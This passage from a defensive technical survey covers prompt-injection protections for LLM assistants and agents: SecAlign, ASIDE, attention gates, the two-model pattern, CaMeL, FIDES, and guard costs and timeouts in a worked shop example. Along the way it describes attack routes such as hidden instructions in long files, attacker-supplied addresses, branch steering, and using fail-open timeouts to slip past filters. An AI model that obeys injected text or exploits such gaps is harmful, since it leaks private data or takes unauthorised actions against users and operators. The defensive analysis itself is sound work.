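For Llama 3.3 70B, the method trains 46,080 parameters, compared with 349 million for SecAlign. The strongest trained attacker succeeded 1% of the time against the gated Llama model and 10% against a gated GPT-OSS-20B, compared with 97% against the ungated GPT-OSS-20B. Accuracy after five worked examples was 54.8%, close to the original model's 56.3%. An attacker who knew all the model's weights could still break it, but needed about three times as much computing to succeed in half the cases.

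The gates in these tests treat the system prompt and the user's message as equally trusted. They can protect the shop from a supplier's file, but they do nothing when a customer asks directly what is in the staff notes.

### Whether perfect separation is possible

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can guarantee that a standard model separates instructions from data. They say a model has "semantic-faithful control" if its decisions about refusals, tool calls and stored memory depend only on what untrusted text means, not on how it is written. Two paraphrases of a request must therefore lead to the same decision.

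Their argument starts with the overlap between instructions and data. If someone has to guess a token's origin from its representation, and both origins are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

½(1 − TV)

The total variation distance (TV) between two sources is 0 when their distributions are identical and 1 when they never overlap. Pant and colleagues compared published system prompts with 50,000 user messages and found that, with Llama 3.1's tokenizer, the two token distributions overlapped by 51.7% (1 − TV = 0.517). The best guess of a token's source from its embedding alone would therefore be wrong about 26% of the time.

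Untrusted text must influence the model's decisions, because a model that gave it no attention couldn't answer questions about it. A defence inside the model therefore has to learn which influences to ignore. But training covers a finite number of examples, and the same meaning can be worded in endless ways, so correct behaviour in training doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on other wordings.

The first step is weaker for a whole request than for a single token. Later layers combine each token with its context, including the role markers, and could in principle separate the two sources completely. Pant and colleagues assume they don't. In support, they measured how much the average activations for system prompts and user messages differ at five layers, but this doesn't show whether the individual activations overlap. They also compared different texts, when the relevant comparison is the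 same text in both roles.

The last step shows that training can't certify a model, but it doesn't show that every model will fail. A useless model that refuses every request and never calls a tool satisfies the definition. A model that obeyed every hidden instruction, however it was worded, would satisfy it too, so the property differs from resistance to prompt injection. In the researchers' experiment, two small models refused all five attacks, and only the length and style of their answers changed. The argument is a sound warning against promises of perfect safety, but it gives no estimate of how often attacks succeed.

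Pant and colleagues say that ASIDE escapes the theorem because its labels are part of the architecture and untrusted text can't forge them. That is true of the first step, and Zverev and colleagues' classifier told rotated and unrotated embeddings apart with 100% accuracy at the first layer. But the rotated tokens then pass through the same attention layers as the instructions and can still affect every decision. The model also learns what the rotation means from a finite set of examples. It can recognise data reliably and still follow instructions in it, as the remaining 28% attack success rate on one test shows.

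The same goes for attention gates that stay partly open, and for *Origin Is All You Need* (2026), in which the application attaches an origin label to each token. This method reduced by more than a factor of ten the success of two attacks optimised against an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An attacker can't change the label but can keep changing the text the model reads. A firm guarantee needs a barrier that untrusted text can't influence, such as ordinary code outside the model that decides which tool calls to allow.

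### Long inputs and access to the model

Most of these methods have little evidence behind them for long inputs, and most require access that a customer of a hosted model doesn't have.

| Method | Who can apply it | Evidence on long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Delimiters and warnings | Anyone who writes the prompt | McCauley and colleagues tested single requests only |
| Instruction ranking | The model's maker, or a developer who can train an open model | Guo and colleagues report no results by input length |
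| SecAlign | Anyone who can run Meta's released models or train an open one | Failed on long documents |
| ASIDE | A developer with the weights who can change the model's code and retrain it | Single-turn tasks only |
| Attention gates | A developer with the weights who can change the attention code | Main attack tests used short benchmarks |

Liu and colleagues' results for SecAlign show why tests on long inputs matter. The 8-billion-parameter Meta-SecAlign model had attack success rates close to 0% on earlier benchmarks, where inputs typically run from tens to a few hundred tokens. On synthetic academic papers of thousands of tokens or more, a simple attack succeeded every time, both against Meta-SecAlign and against Llama 3.1 8B with no defence. The SecAlign training therefore gave no measurable protection in this test.

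Length may not be the only cause. The hidden text was a request for a high rating, which is a normal part of a paper review, whereas SecAlign's training examples contain a separate, competing instruction. Liu and colleagues found that attacks kept working when they changed the hidden text's position, format and goal, but those tests don't isolate the effect of length. *PISanitizer* (2025) also found Meta-SecAlign ineffective on long inputs, and attributed this to attacks optimised by software to make the model follow the injected instructions.

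With a hosted model, the shop can't rotate embeddings or add gates, but it can pass a customer's attachment to the model as a tool result instead of pasting it into the customer's message. The file then gets the role marker that the model was trained to give the lowest priority, and the customer's request keeps a separate one. The shop should test this by hiding instructions at several positions in files of the maximum length it accepts, because a model that ignores them in a one-page receipt may still follow them in a 900-page file.

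## Designing the application so that untrusted text cannot trigger actions

A developer can also assume that the model will sometimes obey a hidden instruction, and limit the damage this can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) sets out the principle that once an agent (a model that can use tools) has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

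If a file's contents can't determine which tool runs or set sensitive values, such as who receives a payment, the safety of those actions doesn't depend on the file's length or on a filter finding malicious instructions in it.

The application also has to control what an answer can contain, because a link can send private data to another website when the user clicks it, and an image address can do so as soon as the application displays the image. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), the software developer Simon Willison recommends allowing links only to approved sites.

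### Permission checks in tool code

The shop can put its refund limit in the function that makes the payment:

```
refund(order_number, amount):
    customer = the person logged in
    lock the order, so that no other refund on it can run
    if the order does not belong to customer: refuse
    if amount is not above 0: refuse
    if refunds so far + amount > 100: refuse
    pay the amount and add it to refunds so far
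```

The customer's identity comes from the login, so nothing in the conversation can change it. Without the lock, two requests for $60 could arrive together, and each could pass the check before the code recorded the other.

A customer with 50 orders could still get the assistant to refund $5,000, so the shop may also want a limit per customer or per day.

Permission checks can also limit what the model reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that an assistant acting for a user should have only that user's access. Their booking assistant can find free times in a calendar but can't read event descriptions, where someone else might have hidden an instruction.

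### Approval by a person

Some decisions are too complicated for a fixed limit. A $300 refund may be fair, so the application could hold it for an employee's approval. Code has to enforce the wait, because an instruction to wait can disappear from the conversation, as Yue reported in the OpenClaw incident. The approval screen should show the order number, amount and recipient from the tool call itself, because hidden text could influence a description written by the model.

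Willison expects users to learn to click "OK" as fast as possible when asked to approve actions, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe ones. Even a careful reviewer can miss private data hidden in an email as invisible characters. Review is also much harder through a voice assistant than on a desktop computer.

Approval works best for a few important actions, because an employee who gets 500 requests a day probably can't look up each order.

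### Choosing actions before reading the data

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that make agents more secure but less flexible. The simplest is the action selector, in which the model only translates a customer's message into one of a few predefined actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order. The result goes straight to the customer, and the model never reads it. A customer may still get the model to choose the wrong action, but every action on the list is safe for that customer to trigger. However, the assistant can't handle a request its developer didn't anticipate.

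In the plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a list of actions before it reads any untrusted data. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. The plan is to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can change the email's text.

A plan gives less protection when it uses powerful tools. Even if an agent commits to only searching for files and moving them, hidden text could still get it to move private files to a public folder.

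The context-minimisation pattern can help protect against a malicious user, which a fixed plan and a separate channel for data don't do. It removes the user's message once it has served its purpose. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add text meant to win a large discount. The model turns the request into a database search, the application deletes the message, and the model writes the quote from the search results alone. The model then can't respond to anything else the customer mentioned.

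### Two models, one without tools

Willison's two-model pattern separates the model that acts from the model that reads. The privileged model can use tools but never receives untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary code, passes values between them. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the process is:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email.
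2. The controller stores the email under a name, such as VAR1, and gives the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1.
4. The controller sends the email to the quarantined model and stores its summary as VAR2.
5. The privileged model tells the controller to display VAR2 to the user.

An instruction in the email can affect the summary but never reaches the model that has tools. Willison allows one exception, for when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check the choice and pass it to the model that has tools.

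Willison calls this solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection. A user can also defeat it by pasting an attacker's text into the request.

This design has another weakness, which Willison learned of later. If the quarantined model has to find the address where the assistant will send a document, hidden text can make it return an attacker's address, and the privileged model will use that address without reading it.

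### Reading each part of a long document separately

The map-reduce pattern, named after a method of spreading large computations over many machines, is a special case of the two-model pattern that suits long inputs. Suppose a supplier sends the shop 900 pages of terms, and an employee wants to know which pages limit refunds for water damage. The application could work like this:

1. Code splits the file into pages.
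2. For each page, code makes a separate model call containing the question and that page. The model has no tools and receives no other page.
3. The model answers "yes" or "no", and code rejects anything else.
4. Code lists the pages marked "yes" for the employee to read.

In the "map" step, a separate model call reads each page, and the "reduce" step combines the answers. An instruction on page 412 can change the answer for that page but not for the others, because the other calls don't read it. A yes-or-no answer also can't carry an instruction to the code or model that uses it next.

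The type of answer determines how much influence can get through:

| Permitted answer | What an attacker can pass on |
|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit |
| One of eight categories | 3 bits |
| A whole number from 0 to 100 | Less than 7 bits |
| Any number | No fixed limit, because digits can encode text |
| A name of up to 30 characters | A short phrase |
| A free-text summary | A complete instruction |

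Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest using a pattern check to confirm that an answer is a number. The check should also limit the number's range. Suppose a model rates 20 product reviews from 1 to 5, and the 19 honest ones each get a 2. If the manipulated one gets a 5, the average rises only to 2.15. If the code accepted any number and the manipulated review got 1,000, the average would be 51.9. The median would be 2 in both cases.

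The reduce step can also undo the protection in other ways. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model call for each file decides whether it is an invoice, and another model then writes and sends the email. A malicious file can cause the first model to mark it as an invoice, but it can do nothing more as long as the second model attaches the files without reading them. If the second model reads the files to describe them, any instructions in them could affect how it uses its email tool.

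Separating the parts of an input helps most when they have different authors. When a model scores job applications one at a time, an applicant can use hidden text to raise their own score but not to lower anyone else's. But the supplier wrote all 900 pages and could influence all 900 answers. The shop's protection then comes from the fixed type of answer and what the code does with it. A dishonest supplier could hide a clause by making every answer "no", but couldn't trigger a refund.

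The application also misses any meaning that depends on reading several pages together. If page 3 defines "accidental damage" and page 700 excludes it, no single call receives both pages. Guard models that read a file in pieces have the same gap. In map-reduce, however, no model with tools reads the file, so the gap can cause wrong answers but not unauthorised actions.

Ordinary mistakes also add up. If the model wrongly marks 1% of irrelevant pages, the employee gets about nine extra pages to check. That is manageable for a search, but it would be a serious fault in a system that rejected a claim whenever the model marked any page.

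Someone also has to choose the questions before the model reads the data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest comparing products by checking each review against fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use", which a model could propose in advance. A question such as whether the terms are fair overall can't be answered one page at a time.

### CaMeL on one request

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, extends the two-model pattern to requests that need several steps. It also addresses the problem of the attacker's address. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

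1. **Plan.** The privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the last email, extracts an address, and sends the reminder there.
2. **Fetch.** An interpreter, the software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email. It labels the text with its source and with who may read it.
3. **Extract.** The quarantined model reads the email and must return something in the form of an email address. The interpreter gives the address the same label as the email, because one came from the other.
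4. **Check.** Before sending anything, the interpreter runs the policy for the email tool, a small function that allows or refuses the call. In this example, the policy accepts a recipient the user already trusts. For an unknown address, the application can ask the user.
5. **Send.** If the call passes, the interpreter sends the reminder.

Hidden text in the email may still make the quarantined model return an attacker's address. The extraction step accepts the address because it has the right form, but the address is labelled as coming from an untrusted email and is not a recognised address under the policy.

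The program can contain branches, such as "if the email mentions a new time, update the calendar". Untrusted data can affect which of these branches runs but can't add new ones. The privileged model has to write the program without knowing what the tools will return, so the developer has to document the format of every tool's results.

### CaMeL's results and overhead

The AgentDojo benchmark has 97 harmless tasks, which testers combine with hidden instructions to measure how often attacks succeed. *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival to CaMeL, reports that none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded. But in the same tests, CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. Under attack, CaMeL completed 195 of the 629 tasks and SecureClaw completed 356.

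CaMeL's policy checks account for some of the tasks it fails to complete. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning the checks on halves the number of banking tasks CaMeL completes.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less with stronger models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL without policies on 112 industrial tasks that a coordinating agent shared among four other agents. Across five models, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

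They also divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and tested 949 attacked tasks for each model and set-up. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. Multi-CaMeL is their version of CaMeL for groups of agents.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
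| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so this test can't show that CaMeL makes it more secure. Attacks adapted to a model work much better than a fixed set of attacks, as Shilov and colleagues found with GPT-5.6 Luna. CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on the wording of an attack, so adapting the wording should help an attacker much less.

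CaMeL also uses more tokens than an agent with no defence. On the median AgentDojo task with GPT-4o, *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

Small models often can't write the programs CaMeL needs. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested 15 open models, most of them with 12 billion parameters or fewer, and found that these programs failed to run in up to 68% of attempts. Their alternative, CapLite, uses code to block any action whose recipient, amount, object or destination the user didn't state, and doesn't require the model to write a program or policy. It completed 29.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 27.2% for CaMeL, and used 18% as many tokens. The shop could use the same rule for an employee's requests, but the rule wouldn't stop a customer from stating a false amount.

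### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL's labels are an example of information-flow control, an older computer security method that tracks where data came from and where it may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

Labels combine by fixed rules. If Ann, Ben and Cal may read one document, and Ben, Cal and Dee may read another, only Ben and Cal may read text based on both. Trust works the other way, because text based on a trusted and an untrusted source is untrusted. FIDES can then enforce two policies before a tool call:

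- An important action can run only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it.
- A message can go out only if everyone who will receive it may read all the data it is based on.

The rule about important actions blocks a lot of harmless work in an ordinary agent, because once the agent has read one untrusted email, everything it does next counts as influenced by that email. FIDES avoids this by replacing untrusted values with variable names, as in the two-model pattern, but leaves trusted values visible. It chooses its next action after each tool result, whereas CaMeL writes a full program at the start.

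Costa and colleagues measured the percentage of harmless AgentDojo tasks that GPT-4o completed:

| Design | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Without policies, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent. With policies, Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks against either design. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three against FIDES, but the researchers checked these by hand and judged that they were not real attacks. Some such disagreements arose because the researchers' policies allow certain actions, such as sending Slack messages without links. Their count of zero therefore means that no attack broke the policies they had written.

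On travel tasks, FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent with policies because GPT-4o often handled the hidden values badly. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES's score on those tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

### When the data has to decide the next step

Some requests require untrusted data to influence the agent's actions. A user might ask an assistant to read a bill and pay it, or to carry out today's tasks from a shared list. Costa and colleagues classify 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks as depending on data in this way, but only 5% of its office tasks. FIDES blocks many of these banking tasks on purpose.

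Some tasks that depend on untrusted text are possible if a quarantined model reads the text and returns an answer of a fixed type, such as yes or no. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model can answer "yes" or "no", and the policy can allow the main model to act on that answer. The quarantined model then extracts the date and the names, which go into the calendar without the main model reading them. An attacker can cause a false meeting to appear, but can't make the assistant do anything else.

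Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to isolate, because they normally look at the screen before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan in advance for everything the agent might encounter. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The method kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

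The isolation also left a weakness that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. If a plan includes a step for closing a cookie notice, an attacker can get the agent to click an advertisement that looks like one. The isolation does not prevent this, because the click is part of the approved plan.

Text in an email can make even an isolated model produce a misleading summary, such as one that leaves out a complaint, or an empty one. A policy that accepted only trusted values would prevent this, but it would also rule out summarising emails from strangers. An application can at least show which file a summary came from and link to the original.

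### Longer tasks and groups of agents

Isolation protects actions however long the input is, but it can make an agent less useful as a task gets longer because labels accumulate. This problem is known as label creep. Suppose an agent makes 20 tool calls in random order, and one of them returns sensitive data. If the label stays on everything the agent does from then on, an average of 10.5 of the 20 calls carry it. If four of the calls return sensitive data, the average rises to 16.8. The policies may block any of these calls, including harmless ones.

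In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread when several agents share a task. Giving the sensitive tools to particular agents reduced the spread. Adding more agents also reduced it, but the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. No arrangement stopped the spread completely. The simulation involved no language models and counted labelled calls instead of failed tasks, so it doesn't show how many tasks would fail in a real system.

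Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need safe ways to remove labels. *APPA* (2026) takes a related approach by letting a blocked agent look for a permitted way to continue. For example, the agent can inspect untrusted data in a separate branch of its work, which keeps the label out of its main context.

Labels can also get lost when agents pass messages to each other. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, a coordinating agent summarized information from a database agent in a message to a notification agent. All three used CaMeL, but the notification agent treated the whole message as a trusted request, so an instruction hidden in the database made it send private data to an outside address. Multi-CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data separately and refusing any instruction that depends on a tool's output. It lowered the completion rate on the industrial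 tasks by a further 3.2 points on average.

### Errors in policies and in the software

Someone has to write a policy for every important tool and update it when the tool changes. *SPA* (2026) points out that when a system has detailed rules for each tool, its guarantees depend on every rule being correct and complete. A missing rule can leave a gap that label tracking cannot close. The shop has only two tools, so its developer can review every rule, but an office assistant connected to dozens of services would need far more work. Willison is especially wary of designs that expect ordinary users to think about security policies.

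Asking a model to write the rules is risky too. Xu and colleagues also tested Progent, in which the agent's own model writes a policy that code enforces. The policies let attacks through on 14 of the 15 models they tested, most of which were small.

A developer can find some mistakes in a plan before any of it runs. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) converts CaMeL's program into a diagram of every path it could take and checks each path against rules about the whole task. For example, a rule might forbid an agent from disconnecting a computer from the network until a person has approved it. If a path breaks a rule, the privileged model gets a description of the problem and can revise the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

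The software that tracks labels can also have gaps, and Garby and colleagues found one in how CaMeL handles steps that don't run. Suppose a program sets a public value to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a customer's account balance is low. If the balance is high, the change never runs, so the value keeps its public label even though it reveals that the balance is high. This is a smaller risk than a missing policy, because an attacker who can't influence the plan can exploit the gap only if the plan already contains such a step.

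Garby and colleagues built a system without this gap and used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to prove that its tracking is sound. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without policies, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The proof covers how labels move through a program, but not whether the developer labeled the data correctly.

### Untrusted customers and the staff notes

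CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user's request as trusted. This works when an employee asks an assistant to read a supplier's file, but not for the shop's public assistant, because a dishonest customer could ask for a plan that issues a refund. CaMeL would protect honest customers from instructions in their attachments, but the shop would still need the checks in its refund function to protect itself from dishonest ones.

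Those checks can't enforce the notes rule. Information-flow labels can, but only by blocking whole answers. The label on the notes would list staff as the only permitted readers, and every answer the model wrote after reading the notes would inherit that label. The application would have to withhold the answer from the customer even if it mentioned nothing from the notes, so the shop might as well keep the notes out of the model's input.

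The assistant can still use a small part of the notes. Suppose it needs to check whether staff have promised a customer a replacement. A quarantined model could read the notes and answer "yes" or "no", and the main model would receive only that answer. The main model would then have nothing else from the notes to reveal, however long the conversation became.

The shop has to accept that the customer may learn the answer. The developer also has to write the question in advance and keep the customer's messages out of the quarantined model's input, because customers who could choose the questions could work out what a note says one answer at a time.

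## Costs, false alarms and testing in one worked application

Suppose the shop's assistant handles 10,000 requests a day. 9,900 of them contain 2,000 tokens of conversation each, and the other 100 contain 200,000 tokens each because the customer has attached a long file. The short requests add up to 19.8 million tokens and the long ones to 20 million, so 1% of requests contain about half the conversation tokens. Each request also includes the same 2,000 tokens of system prompt and tool definitions, and each answer is 300 tokens long. These traffic figures are invented, but the example uses real prices.

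### The bill without any filter

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Storing text in the cache for five minutes cost $2.50 per million tokens, and reading it back cost $0.10. On 21 November, OpenAI's *Flagship models* listed the same prices for GPT-6.2 Sol, with storage lasting 30 minutes instead of five. These are the shop's daily costs with Sonnet 5.5:

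| Item | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations and files | 39.8 million | $79.60 | $79.60 |
| System prompt and tool definitions | 20 million | $40.00 | $3.38 |
| Answers | 3 million | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| Total | 62.8 million | $149.60 | $112.98 |

The cached figure assumes that the shop stores the system prompt again every five minutes. Caching also saves money when a customer asks a second question about a long file. Storing a 200,000-token file costs 50 cents, compared with 40 cents to read it without caching, but each later reading costs 2 cents. The table leaves out this saving because it treats all conversations and files as new text.

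A separate guard doesn't share the main model's cache, so it may scan the same file again at every turn. The application can avoid this by saving the guard's result for each piece of the file. It must discard the saved results when the guard or its threshold changes.

### Five options on the same traffic

The table compares five ways of protecting the assistant, assuming that almost all requests are harmless.

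| Option | Added cost per day | Added delay | Harmless requests blocked per day | Staff notes rule | $100 refund rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000-token cap | Saves $40 | Almost none | 100, all long | Stops only attacks that need long text | The same |
| Chunked guard | $4 | 0.4 seconds for short requests, 36 for long ones | About 40 short and 32 long | Misses a polite question | Flags some manipulation |
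| Cascade | $10 | The same, plus a second check on 5% of requests | 8 to 72 | The same gap | Flags more manipulation |
| Stronger model as judge | $169 | One more model call per request | About 30 short and 1 long | Can catch a polite question | Can flag manipulation |
| Isolation | Under $1 | Almost none | None, but refunds above $100 need an employee | Limits a leak to one yes-or-no answer | Enforces it fully |

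The length cap saves money because the main model no longer reads the long files. But if each of the 100 blocked customers takes five minutes of an employee's time, the shop needs more than eight extra hours of work a day. In a high-income country, that would cost far more than $40, so the cap makes sense there only if most customers can paste in the relevant page instead.

**Chunked guard.** On 29 August 2026, Google Cloud listed *Model Armor* at $0.10 per million tokens after the first 2 million each month. At that price, scanning all the conversations and files costs about $4 a day. The delays in the table are based on Meta's figure of 92.4 milliseconds per 512-token piece for the larger Prompt Guard 2, with the pieces scored one after another. A short request has 4 pieces and a long one has 391. Eight processors in parallel would cut the long request's delay from 36 seconds to about 4.5.

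If the guard wrongly flags 0.1% of pieces and its errors are independent, each short request has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm and each long one has a 32% chance. The average over all requests is only 0.7%, even though the guard wrongly blocks about a third of customers with long files.

The shop can't assume that this guard would also catch the 97.5% of attacks that Meta reports, because Meta used a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts. If the guard flagged 1% of harmless pieces, it would wrongly flag about 390 short requests and 98 of the 100 long ones. Meta reports that the larger model prevented 81.2% of attacks in AgentDojo's simulated tasks, at a setting that reduced useful work by 3%.

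Overlapping the pieces means scanning more of them. F5's *Prompt Guard* describes an experimental filter for the company's AI gateway that by default overlaps each piece with half of the previous one. On the shop's traffic, that would raise the number of pieces from 78,700 to 147,400 a day. If errors were still independent, the guard would flag about 54 of the long requests instead of 32, but overlapping pieces share text and so tend to share errors. F5's filter also skips assistant messages by default, so an instruction from an attachment could escape scanning if compaction had copied it into a summary marked as an assistant message.

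Most flags would be false even with a good guard. If 10 requests a day are attacks and the guard catches 9 of them, staff have to find those 9 among 81 flagged requests. Reviewing all 81 takes almost seven hours at five minutes each.

**Cascade.** At the looser 1% threshold, the guard passes about 490 harmless requests a day, or 5% of the total, to a judge. These include almost all the long files, so a judge that reads each flagged request in full would process about half of the shop's text. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, at $4 per million input tokens, this would cost about $82 a day. The cost of a cascade therefore depends on the share of tokens passed to the judge, not the share of requests.

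The judge can instead read only each flagged piece and the pieces on either side. This costs less than $6 a day for about 790 extracts and 1.2 million tokens, but the judge can't then connect passages that are far apart. If it clears 90% of the false flags, the shop still blocks 72 harmless requests a day, the same as with the chunked guard alone. If it clears 99%, the shop blocks about 8.

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone, but the shop can't copy that design with a hosted model.

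**Stronger model as judge.** If Opus 5.5 reads every request and writes a 50-token verdict, the check costs $169 a day, 50% more than the assistant itself. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model that Anthropic recommends for classification, would cost about $12 a day. Its input price rises from $0.10 to $0.50 per million tokens when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, so the 100 long requests account for $10 of that. Splitting each long file into three parts would cut the total to about $4, close to the price of the dedicated guard.

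The judge's false alarms in the table are based on Gemini 2.5 Flash's rates in the Google DeepMind test, which were 0.3% on short prompts and 0.7% on long ones. That test was about cyberattacks, so the rates are only a rough guide for a shop. But they show why a model that reads a whole document can raise fewer false alarms on customers' long files than a guard that makes hundreds of separate decisions.

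The judge can run at the same time as the main model to reduce the delay. The application then has to hold back the answer and any tool call until the verdict arrives, so customers no longer see the answer appear word by word.

**Isolation.** The refund function needs only a database lookup to check an order's total. For the notes, the shop can use the quarantined model to answer one fixed question, whether staff have promised a replacement. Because the question doesn't depend on the customer's message, the application can run the model when an employee edits a note and save the answer. Running it on every request instead, with 500 tokens of notes and instructions each time, would cost about 50 cents a day with Haiku 5.5.

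Running the whole assistant under CaMeL would add about $200 a day at the token overhead measured on AgentDojo, and it would still treat a dishonest customer's request as trusted.

If the main model does need the full notes, the shop can check the model's answers instead of its inputs. Each 300-token answer fits in one piece, so a guard with a 0.1% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 10 answers a day, however long the customers' files are. Scanning each day's 3 million tokens of answers would cost 30 cents at Google Cloud's rate, but the shop would need a guard that can compare an answer with the notes, which costs more to run.

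The assistant could also answer questions about a flagged file and leave any refund to an employee, instead of blocking the customer. The 32 customers with wrongly flagged long files would then get an answer, and only those who wanted a refund would have to wait.

### Combining filters

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks, and the application blocks a request if either one flags it. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first filter misses 100. If the filters' errors are independent, the second catches 90 of those, and 10 attacks (1%) get through. If the filters share half their misses, the second catches only 50, and 50 attacks (5%) get through.

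The application could instead block a request only when both filters flag it. The table also assumes that each filter flags 1% of harmless requests.

| Rule for blocking | Errors | Attacks missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either filter flags | Independent | 1% | 1.99% |
| Either filter flags | Half shared | 5% | 1.5% |
| Both filters flag | Independent | 19% | 0.01% |
| Both filters flag | Half shared | 15% | 0.5% |

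The difference between a 1% and a 5% miss rate matters more when an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, the attacker has an even chance of success after 69 attempts at 1%, but after only 14 at 5%.

Filters with the same weakness are likely to miss the same inputs. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the average guard caught only about 25% of unsafe passages in texts of 32,768 words. Two such guards would both miss about 56% of these passages if their errors were independent, and more if both tended to miss passages in the middle of a text. A second filter helps most when it works differently, for example by checking the answer instead of the input. The developer can measure the overlap by running both filters on the same attacks and counting the ones that both miss.

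If both filters miss an attack, the refund function still refuses to take an order's refunds above $100.

### When a filter times out

A filter can fail to give any result because its service is down, overloaded or too slow. The application can then block the request, called failing closed, or let it through unchecked, called failing open. Software products have different defaults:

- Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* says that the platform skips screening and continues when Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region.
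- LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard* describes a filter for a gateway that passes requests to different models. The gateway returns an error by default when it can't reach the filter, but a developer can set it to let requests through.
- Fiddler, which sells monitoring for AI systems, has separate settings for two kinds of failure. By default, its filter blocks requests when the service is unreachable but lets them through when a check times out.
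- Mend's *error handling* describes a software library that by default continues when a guard fails to run. A strict setting raises an error instead.

A timeout affects long inputs most. Suppose the shop gives the guard five seconds to score the pieces one after another. At 92.4 milliseconds per piece, the guard can finish 54 pieces, or about 27,600 tokens, so all the 200,000-token files time out. If the application fails closed, the timeout acts as an unintended length cap. If it fails open, an attacker can avoid the filter by attaching a long enough file.

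The developer can prevent this by scaling the timeout with the number of pieces, or by capping input at a length the guard can check in time. Per-account limits also matter, because someone could overload the guard with long files and then send an attack while the guard is failing open.

If traffic is even, about 70 requests arrive during a ten-minute filter outage, and failing closed would turn all of those customers away. As a reasonable compromise, the shop could keep answering general questions during an outage but turn off refunds and access to notes. Questions about delivery times can do little damage without a filter.

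Some gaps in protection look the same as a successful check. Google Cloud's integration doesn't screen uploaded documents such as PDFs, so the shop would have to send an attached warranty to Model Armor separately. When a developer turns on the integration for a whole project from the command line, by default it only records violations and doesn't block them. Promptfoo is a tool for testing language-model applications, and its guide *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* warns that an unblocked answer doesn't prove that screening took place. The shop's log should therefore record "not checked" separately from "passed", and show how often inputs of each length go unchecked.

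### Testing by length, position and depth

Short requests make up 99% of the shop's traffic, so a single average would mostly reflect them. The test plan therefore needs separate results for long inputs. The shop could use a smaller version of Chen and colleagues' needle test and add a test of conversation depth.

| Test | What changes | What stays the same | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
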